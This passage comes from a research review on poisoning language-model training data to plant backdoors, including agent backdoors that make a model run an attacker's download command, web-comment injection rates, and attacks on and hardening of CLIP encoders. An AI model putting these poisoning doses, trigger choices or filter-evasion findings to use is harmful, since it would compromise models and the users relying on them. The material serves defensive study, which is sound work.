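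The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high for gibberish because it is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but they observed no successful attack with 100.

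The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the required number of documents stayed the same, the required share of the dataset fell by a factor of more than 20.

In the main comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for the dilution by extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data separate the two effects by varying the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and the attack remained about equally effective.

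### The same pattern in smaller experiments

Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded at similar rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

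The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches leaves fewer of these updates. They expect the poisoned examples in real attacks to be spread too thinly for this to matter.

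Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it refused harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

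*SilentCall* (2026) tested whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, this time for backdoors in the tool use of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its 161 fine-tuning runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed one, and installation became common from about 1,000. With 750 poisoned examples and 795 clean ones, nearly half the data were poisoned, so a high share could not make up for too few poisoned examples.

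The proportion of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger. Clean data therefore helped the attacker by training the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. Near the threshold for implanting the backdoor, whether it took hold depended on the random seed of the training run, and the training loss did not indicate whether it had.

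The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the setting. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough to make models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to all models and backdoors. The experiments support only the claim that adding clean data does little to raise the number required for a given backdoor.

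### When should number matter more than share?

An invented example shows why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is v × t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training starts with v at 0, and each poisoned document moves v one hundredth of the remaining distance towards 1. A clean document has t = 0, so v has no effect on the model's output and training leaves v alone. After N poisoned documents,

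v = 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

This gives 0.63 after 100 poisoned documents and 0.92 after 250, whether a million clean documents come between them or a billion. If the misbehaviour becomes visible only when v passes 0.8, then 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few. (The step of one hundredth is chosen to match the experiment.)

Share becomes important if something pulls v back towards 0. Many training methods penalise large weights. Suppose that training continues until it has found the best balance between the error on poisoned documents, which make up a share ε of the data, and a penalty of strength λ. It then minimises

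ε(1 − v)² + λv², which gives v = ε / (ε + λ).

When ε and λ are both 0.001, v is 0.5. With ten times as much data and the same number of poisoned documents, ε falls to 0.0001 and v to about 0.09, so in this case the clean data dilute the poison.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses backdoors in a model with a penalty of this kind, so it states its theory in terms of the share of the data that is poisoned. A larger share can strengthen the response to a faint trigger but weaken the response to a strong one. Pretraining usually passes through the data about once and stops well before reaching such a balance, which may be why the first calculation fits the experiments better. But real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so clean text without the trigger can still alter a backdoor.

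The poisoned share of the training data is also the natural measure when the concern is general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much a poisoned share ε worsens a language model's predictions of clean text. In a smooth model, poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Clean training brings the loss to a minimum, around which it is nearly flat. A small shift therefore raises the loss in proportion to ε², so a poisoned share ten times as large should do a hundred times the damage.

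In their training runs, the damage instead grew as ε raised to a non-integer power, which changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues reproduced such powers in a simple model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and training limits the influence of any single example. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the power is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows along with the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful relative to parameters.

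For q = 3, these powers are 0.6 and about 1.33. Removing nine tenths of the poison would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 21 in the second, so how much a filter helps depends on the training conditions. Halder and colleagues did not measure whether backdoors work, and their theory doesn't predict whether backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. A trigger that never appears in clean data is close to the case in the first calculation above, whereas general damage involves parameters that both clean and poisoned text influence.

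### From gibberish to commands

A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, and its owner would soon notice. Pretrained models also go through post-training, the later stages that turn them into assistants or agents, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. (This is a different team from the one that attacked CLIP's features.)

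The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This post-training used only clean data and consisted of imitation of good examples, training on people's preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and then reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The poisoned data was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the finished agent write a command to download and run the attacker's code.

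The trigger could be a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, or ordinary text that a particular victim's computer would supply by itself. The agents responded much more often to the ordinary text. These were the results for that trigger at a poisoned share of 0.1%, after all post-training:

| Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 tries (%) | Range over three training runs (%) | Success of a single try (%) |
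|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The figures for a single try are a better measure of the backdoor's strength. If every try by the middle-sized model had the same 10.9% chance of success, about 97.5% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.109)³²) would have had at least one success. Only 51.9% did, so the successes were concentrated in particular prompts and training runs. With the rare string, only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts had a success in 32 tries for the three model sizes.

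Controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored normally on standard tests. After pretraining, those with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

A test for the backdoor right after pretraining could also have missed it. At that point, the largest models wrote the command for an average of 30.2% of prompts in 32 tries, and in one of the three runs for only 1.3%. After the first stage of clean post-training, the average was 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests before the backdoor became usable.

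### Comparing the doses

The two studies of pretraining may disagree less than they appear to about how much poison an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues' dose of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, almost 240 times as much. But Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on their largest model, using the rare string and a single training run for each dose. With a dose of 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the finished agent still wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts.

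| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, after post-training |
| The same, single run | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% of prompts, after post-training |
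| The same size, ordinary text, three runs | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts, after post-training |

At a similar dose, the simple backdoor worked reliably, but the more dangerous one barely worked. The 1.4% corresponds to about 14 of 1,000 prompts. The researchers found a lower rate, 0.8%, with twenty times as much poison, and they attributed the difference to chance, since each figure comes from one run. The result is evidence that a trace of the backdoor can survive at this dose, but not that an attacker could rely on it.

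The poison's effect depends on how it is presented to the model, as well as on model size and dose. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of presenting it, and the figures above are for the more effective one. With the other, the largest models wrote the attacker's command for 3.2% of prompts instead of 92.7%, even though the dose and trigger were of the same kind.

The studies also varied different things. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew, so their experiment could separate number from share. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens. In their comparison of sizes, both the number and the share of poisoned documents stayed the same, and when they lowered the dose, both fell together. Their results therefore cannot settle whether number or share matters for this backdoor. What they tested was whether a larger model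 keeps more of the same poison, and over their range it did. (Whether larger models resist attacks at the time of use is a separate matter.)

In that comparison, every model received the same data, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, but a developer would normally give a larger model more data. If the number of poisoned documents stayed the same, they would make up a smaller share of the larger model's data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by training models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes and then giving them all full post-training.

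### Does clean training wash the poison out?

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the poisoning ended, and this slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The attack had worked almost perfectly in every case at the start, but its success rate fell by different amounts depending on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but ended up stronger, so a high success rate straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

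Sanderson and colleagues found that backdoors persisted much less. They planted backdoors during fine-tuning in models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean examples of people's preferences. The backdoors' success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that preference training had almost no effect on their backdoor.

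One likely reason for the difference is how closely the clean data related to the behavior the backdoor caused. The backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' models made them comply with harmful requests, and preference training countered this directly by teaching them to avoid harmful answers. Hu and colleagues also used preference data about safe conversation, but their backdoor concerned terminal commands, which such data hardly covers.

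Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training disables a backdoor without removing it. They base this on runs in which the backdoor returned when they poisoned the preference data as well, even in some cases where neither set of poisoned data worked alone. But the model in those runs never had clean preference training, so they aren't evidence of what such training leaves behind. In a more relevant experiment, they poisoned the fine-tuning data, gave the model a clean round of preference training, and then poisoned a second round. The second round failed to revive the original backdoor, which suggests that the clean round had removed most of it.

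*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning, whereas in the experiments of Hu and colleagues they kept more. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the smallest model's preference for the favoured company was 18.6 percentage points higher than a clean model's, and the largest model's was 19.0 points higher. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

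The poison used by Graf and colleagues had no trigger. It changed the model's general opinion of two companies, which clean training can affect whenever it touches on related matters. A backdoor is harder for clean training to change, because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so do little to alter the model's response to it. The two studies also cover mostly different model sizes. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive, and later experiments haven't established a general rule about how it varies with size. A developer can't assume that post-training will remove a backdoor unless that training happens to work against the planted behaviour.

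### How much poison would reach the training data?

Most of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. On the real web, a poisoned page reaches a model only if it is collected, converted to plain text and kept by several filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments that an outsider adds to other people's pages would get through these steps. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the same kind of processing that produced Dolma 3, a recent public dataset.

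They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text. General rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the remaining pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest. Multiplying the last three figures gives about 5.5%, and the chance for the whole process is

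0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. This estimate could be too low. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 such comments to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents, and would have to try more than six million pages. The estimate also assumes an attacker can post on every page with a comment section, although some sites require users to sign in or block automated posts. It is based on one public set of filters, which may differ from those of commercial developers.

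The same method can rule out a route for planting a defect, such as automatically placed advertisements. Their text hardly ever reaches the training data because the usual collection process saves a page before the advertisements load.

### Filters and other defences

If the number of poisoned documents determines whether a backdoor takes hold, adding clean data is a poor defence and removing poison is a better one. An attacker who needs n poisoned documents in the training data must plant n/(1 − r) if a filter catches a share r of them. With n = 250, a filter that catches 99% raises the requirement to 25,000, which might deter someone posting by hand but not someone with automated tools. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison. Their most effective poison read like ordinary prose, so it had few features that a filter could detect.

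Graf and colleagues propose filters that consider where text came from as well as how it reads. Developers could remove comments before processing a page, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous contributions, or compare copies of a page from different dates and inspect what outsiders have added. Website owners could require people to sign in and limit how often they post. Existing filters judge the quality of whole documents, and they stopped inserted comments only slightly more often than natural ones. Of the pages that reached these filters, 5.5% passed with inserted comments, compared with 7.2% with their original comments.

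Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish. But about two thirds of false or slanted claims survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps a text's meaning. This defence may therefore work best against crude backdoors.

A backdoor is hard to find in a finished model when nobody knows the trigger. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors in encoders or agents, and a search for triggers has to cover an enormous number of possible inputs. The ordinary-text trigger makes the search harder because it worked almost exactly as often with examples that were not in the poisoned data as with those that were.

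For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the model can do. Whatever the trigger, the backdoor in their experiments can cause harm only if the model issues a command. The system around the model can run commands in an isolated environment, allow only those on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures don't depend on finding the poison, and they limit the damage from ordinary mistakes. They protect less against harm in the text itself, such as a slanted recommendation or a subtle flaw in a program the model writes for someone else to run.

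## Can robustness be inherited as well?

Robustness can pass from a foundation model to the systems built on it, at least when developers leave the shared part unchanged. Researchers have trained CLIP's image encoder to resist altered images and then put it into existing systems. Those systems became much better at resisting altered images. There is far less evidence that the protection survives further training on ordinary data.

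These experiments test the choke-point argument, the hope that one defence can protect every downstream model. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, use CLIP as an example of a shared vulnerability, because LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP all rely on its features. If the same attack can affect all three through CLIP, replacing it with a robust encoder might protect them.

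### The price of the inner search

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the outer minimization searches for parameters that withstand it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with K gradient steps.

Those steps account for most of the computation. In ordinary training, each update needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute how the loss depends on the parameters. Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass to compute how the loss depends on the pixels, so an update with K attack steps takes K + 1 pairs of passes. With ten attack steps, a training run that ordinarily takes one week would take about 11 weeks on the same hardware.

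For this reason, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), researchers have typically used adversarial training on small models and small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Most work on CLIP avoids the problem by briefly fine-tuning the finished encoder with adversarial training. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues went through ImageNet's 1.28 million images twice with ten attack steps per update, which required about 28 million pairs of forward and backward passes. OpenAI's original training went through 400 million images 32 times, which required 12.8 billion pairs. The fine-tuning therefore took about 0.2% as much computation as the pretraining, which matches the researchers' own estimate.

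### Early results with image classifiers

Before CLIP existed, Shafahi and others showed that a classifier could inherit robustness from an adversarially trained network if they retrained only the last layer. When they retrained the whole network, they needed an additional technique to preserve the robustness.

A linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder inherits the encoder's limit on how far the features can move, but whether that limit is enough depends on the task. Suppose no allowed change to an image can move the features by more than a distance D. If the classifier has weight vector w, its score can move by at most |w| × D, where |w| is the length of w. If D is 0.5 and |w| is 2, the score moves by at most 1, so an image that clears the decision threshold by 1.5 is safe. But if the new task needs fine distinctions and training produces a weight vector of length 10, the bound on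 the score's movement rises to 5, even though the encoder is the same.

Salman and others (2020) fine-tuned adversarially trained ImageNet models on other tasks. These models were often more accurate on the new tasks than ordinary ones, even though they had been less accurate on ImageNet. The result suggests that robust features are useful, but it concerns accuracy on unaltered images. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models could still resist an attack, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that robustness transfers.

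### Hardening CLIP with words

CLIP raised a harder version of the problem, because zero-shot users train nothing at all and may name any categories they like. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, asked whether adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset could protect CLIP on others. Their method, TeCoA, uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the training. Let f' be the image encoder during fine-tuning and t_k the text features of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for category k. The similarity between an altered image and each phrase is

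s_k = cos(f'(x + d), t_k),

and for an image whose correct category is y, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s_y) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)) ],

where K is now the number of categories. The attacker looks for a change that turns the image's features away from the right phrase and towards the wrong ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts the image encoder to turn them back, while the text encoder stays as it was.

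Accuracy under attack, averaged over ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning, rose by more than 31 percentage points compared with the original CLIP, so the defence extended to new categories. However, the perturbation budget in training was tiny. Schlarmann and colleagues report that the original TeCoA model was trained with ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, and two attack steps per update.

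TeCoA also made CLIP considerably worse on unaltered images from other datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, attribute this to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. They found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the encoder's parameters further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did. Their remedy adds a penalty when the new encoder's output for an altered image differs from the original CLIP's output for the same image. Across 15 other datasets, average accuracy was 4.99 points higher under attack and 8.72 points higher on unaltered images than with the best earlier method.

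### Keeping the old features

Schlarmann and colleagues traced the damage to two properties of TeCoA's loss. It constrains the image features only in relation to ImageNet's thousand phrases, so a phrase for a category outside ImageNet may no longer match the right pictures. The cosine also ignores the magnitude of the feature vector, so fine-tuning could double an image's features without changing any s_k. A system like LLaVA, which takes the features directly as input, would then receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

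Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It compares the new encoder f' with the original encoder f:

L = max over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of | f'(x + d) − f(x) |².

The attacker looks for the change d that moves the new encoder's features furthest from those the original encoder gives the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Since d = 0 is among the allowed changes, a low loss means that the new encoder's features stay close to the original's on clean images as well as attacked ones. Doubling the features from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave TeCoA's loss unchanged but add 3² + 4² = 25 to this one.

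Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder with each method and two training budgets. They measured zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the accuracy of LLaVA's answers to questions about pictures. The attackers had full access:

| Encoder and training budget | Zero-shot, clean (%) | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 4/255 (%) | LLaVA, clean (%) | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 4/255 (%) |
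|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE's clear advantage is on clean images, where it lost about 7 points less than TeCoA in the zero-shot tests. The methods are close under attack, and one dataset inflates FARE's average. On the lymph-node images, which are classified as tumour or no tumour, the FARE encoder with the larger budget scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at ε = 4/255, no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

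The averages also hide large differences among tasks. With the larger budget, FARE correctly classified 74.4% of attacked pictures on STL10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, but only 2.6% when the task was to identify types of aircraft. Even without an attack, its accuracy on satellite images was 18.3%, down from 62.6% for the original encoder. A developer who needs an encoder for a specialised task like these may get little protection, or lose much of the encoder's accuracy on that task.

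### A repair that fits existing systems

In the LLaVA tests, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder, leaving the language model and the layers that connect it to the encoder unchanged. This partly addresses the objection that a repaired encoder might produce different features and force every developer to retrain. FARE trains the repaired encoder to keep its features close to the old ones, so a company that uses CLIP unchanged could install it much like a software update. Accuracy on clean questions fell by about 6 points with the larger budget and about 3 with the smaller one.

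Hardening the encoder also stopped attacks in which the attacker chooses the exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues altered 25 pictures for each of six sentences, including false financial advice and a link to a website, to try to make LLaVA output the sentence. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded even at ε = 2/255. With either kind of encoder hardened at 4/255, none succeeded, even at ε = 4/255.

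They then tested attacks from one system on another. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, from 115.5 to 25.5. With the four hardened encoders, LLaVA scored between 93.5 and 115.9 on the same pictures. But the attackers had computed these pictures with the original CLIP encoder. Although the hardened encoders are harder to attack, anyone can download them too and attack them directly. When the attacker had full access to LLaVA with the hardened FARE encoder, the caption score fell from 102.4 to 40.9 at ε = 4/255.

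The protection covers only attacks made through images. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests together with an image altered to make it comply. At ε = 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests using the original encoder and 15 using the hardened FARE encoder. With the unaltered image, it complied with 12 and 13 respectively. The hardened encoder removed most of the alteration's effect but did not reduce compliance with requests that LLaVA would have answered anyway. The researchers caution that better attacks might do more damage.

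### Adversarial pretraining from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet exposes the encoder to attacks on only a narrow range of images. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a CLIP model adversarially from scratch on about a billion web images. In each training step, the attacker alters the images to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them with the right ones.

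They estimated that adversarial training requires 5 to 10 times extra compute, and reduced this by using fewer attack steps on smaller images. The model saw 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the pixels in a standard input, with two attack steps. It then saw 512 million larger samples with three steps and 128 million still larger ones with four. By the count above, this takes about 18 billion pairs of passes, compared with 63 billion with ten steps for every update. Training still took about a week on a cluster of Google's specialised chips.

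The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, did much better than the fine-tuned ones on most tests. These are accuracies on clean images and at ε = 4/255, where the original CLIP scored zero on every test:

| Test | Original CLIP, clean (%) | FARE, clean (%) | FARE, attacked (%) | ΔCLIP, clean (%) | ΔCLIP, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
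| Types of car | 79.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Satellite images | 61.4 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that their models gain robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance". Their comparison can't establish this, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than the others, works on larger images than the fine-tuned encoders, and learned from different data with partly rewritten captions. An ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION scored 89.6% at identifying types of car, so much of ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on that task probably comes from its data. To measure how much clean accuracy robustness training sacrifices, one would have to train the same network on the same data without attacks. The comparison with FARE has the same weakness, although the gap of 75 points on attacked images of cars is too wide to be explained by something like a slightly better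 network.

The advantage carried over to LLaVA. With ΔCLIP as its frozen encoder, LLaVA answered 59.6% of questions correctly at ε = 4/255, against 30.5% with FARE. The researchers then trained LLaVA itself to answer questions about adversarially altered pictures. This second round of adversarial training raised accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74.8% to 69.5%. When they tried the same training on a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model stopped working altogether. A robust pretrained model may therefore matter even to developers who do their own adversarial training.

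Both approaches worked less well against larger changes to the image. At ε = 16/255, attacks meant to make LLaVA output an exact sentence succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, but only 3.3% of the time against the version with two rounds of defence. TeCoA's rate was 26.7%, but that doesn't necessarily make it more robust than FARE. The test counts any other output as a failed attack, even a caption unrelated to the picture, and TeCoA produced the least accurate captions.

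### Measured and proven robustness

All these accuracies are upper estimates, because a better attack could lower them. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make models output exact sentences, their attack was far less successful with 500 steps than with the 10,000 they finally used. A tester who stopped at 500 would have thought the original model safer than it was.

A certified guarantee would avoid this problem by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality that could supply part of such a proof. If a and b are two lists of image features and t is a list of text features, then

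| cos(b, t) − cos(a, t) | ≤ 2 |b − a| / |a|.

They use it to show that an encoder whose features stay close to the original's will also give similar zero-shot answers. It would also work for attacks, with a as the features of the clean image and b as those of the altered one. Suppose |a| is 10 and someone has proved that no allowed change moves the features by more than 0.2. Then no similarity can change by more than 0.04. If the best phrase has a similarity of 0.30 and the next best 0.20, the best stays at 0.26 or above and the other at 0.24 or below, so the label cannot change.

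A proof that the features cannot move further than 0.2 is missing. FARE's training searches for the largest movement with ten gradient steps, which gives only a lower bound on how far the features can move. The robust CLIP encoders described here have test results but no such proof.

### What ordinary training can undo

In the experiments where LLaVA inherited CLIP's robustness, the CLIP encoder stayed frozen. Many developers fine-tune more than the last layer, and training on ordinary data does not optimize for robustness.

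They may even reward it for becoming fragile, as an invented example shows. A model has to predict a label y, which is 1 or −1, from two numbers. The number x₁ is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The number x₂ is always exactly 0.05y, so its sign always matches the label. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.1, which is enough to reverse the sign of x₂ but not that of x₁. An adversarially trained model learns to ignore x₂ and uses x₁ as its score, so it is right 90% of the time with or without an attack.

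If a developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data, giving weight to x₂ reduces the training error, and the score might become x₁ + 40x₂. The model is now always right on clean data, because x₂ contributes 2y, which outweighs x₁ when x₁ is wrong. An attacker who shifts x₂ from 0.05y to −0.05y changes that contribution to −2y, which makes the model always wrong. Fine-tuning has raised accuracy on clean data from 90% to 100% and lowered accuracy under attack from 90% to zero, but the developer would have seen only the improvement. If the developer had frozen an encoder that passed on only x₁, the new classifier could not have used x₂.

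It is less clear how often this happens in large models. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) studied ten language models that detect biased or hateful text. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples of the target task, either directly or after training it on 12,000 examples of a related task. They then replaced words in the texts with synonyms and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts for which this changed the answer. The extra training raised that rate in 25 of 30 combinations of model and target task. For GPT-2 on gender bias, it rose from 39.7% to 47.8%, while ordinary accuracy improved from 76.3% to 79.1%. Results were mixed for the three largest models, which the researchers adapted with LoRA.

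The study is evidence that additional ordinary training can make a model easier to attack. It does not show that such training removes a deliberate defence, because none of these models had adversarial training before the extra stage.

Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on three tasks in succession and, as a defence, tried making 10% of the training data adversarial. At the end, one of the attacks succeeded less often on two of the tasks than it did after ordinary training (28.2% against 29.7%, and 26.4% against 33.1%). On the task BERT had learned first, it succeeded more often (25.3% against 21.6%). These figures do not support the researchers' claim that the defence helped especially on that first task.

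### The worst task instead of the worst attack

Some work on "robust pretraining" has another aim and involves no attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*, want a foundation model that does reasonably well on every downstream task, including the hardest. Ordinary pretraining minimises the average loss over its training tasks, and a low average can conceal a task on which the model does badly. They minimise the largest loss instead:

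min over θ of [ max over tasks t of the average over z of L_t(θ, z) ].

Here z is a training example and L_t is the loss on task t. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the maximum is over a short list of tasks instead of all possible changes to an input, so it takes much less computation. At each update, the method gives task t a weight proportional to exp(L_t) and takes a single training step on the weighted sum of the losses. For example, two tasks with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

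The researchers applied this to BERT by treating the prediction of nine kinds of missing word, including verbs and nouns, as separate tasks. On eight standard language tests, the average score rose from 79.6 for the original BERT to 81.4. The lowest original score, for judging whether sentences are grammatical, rose from 52.2 to 61.4, while some of the high scores fell by about 2 points. When the researchers grouped the words but didn't give more weight to the hardest groups, the average was only 79.3, so the improvement seems to come from the weighting.

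Wang, Chen and colleagues expect such models to be less vulnerable to adversarial attacks as well. Their language tests cannot support that because they use unaltered text. A model could do equally well on all eight tests and still fail them all when someone replaces a few words.

### Do weaknesses outlast defences?

A frozen encoder passes on both its weaknesses and its robustness, so any difference in how well the two are inherited must come from further training. Full fine-tuning blocked most of the attacks that Pulfer and colleagues had computed on public encoders, but that result only measures how well images made to attack the original encoder work against the fine-tuned model. Someone who obtains the fine-tuned model can compute new attacks on it, and ordinary fine-tuning does not train a model to resist them.

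Backdoors give better reason to expect that weaknesses are inherited more readily than robustness. Some backdoors survived several stages of clean training, although preference training nearly eliminated others. Robustness to altered inputs is more likely to be lost, because it usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and fine-tuning on clean data trains the model to regain that accuracy.

Researchers could test the asymmetry directly by fine-tuning ordinary, backdoored and adversarially trained versions of one encoder on the same clean data, by the same amount. They would then measure how much of the backdoor and how much of the added robustness remained. The studies of hardened CLIP encoders did not include that comparison, so the asymmetry is plausible but has only indirect support.

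Developers who have to fine-tune the encoder could apply the defence afterwards. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that developers can apply FARE after training a complete system, with little extra computation. However, each developer would then have to do some adversarial training, and a defence in the foundation model was supposed to avoid that repeated work.

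## Do the risks spread to models that share no weights with a large one?

A developer who copies an encoder may copy its weaknesses. Many small models contain no copied weights, but a large model may have written, selected or labelled their training data. If weaknesses also spread through that data, pretrained models have changed the threats to almost all of machine learning, including systems whose builders never downloaded one. Researchers have shown that slight biases can spread this way, but the largest effects occurred when both models came from the same base model.

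### Traits hidden in a teacher's outputs

When the teacher in distillation is a language model, it often generates synthetic training data for the student, such as worked solutions or conversations. The student may come from another company or start from random parameters.

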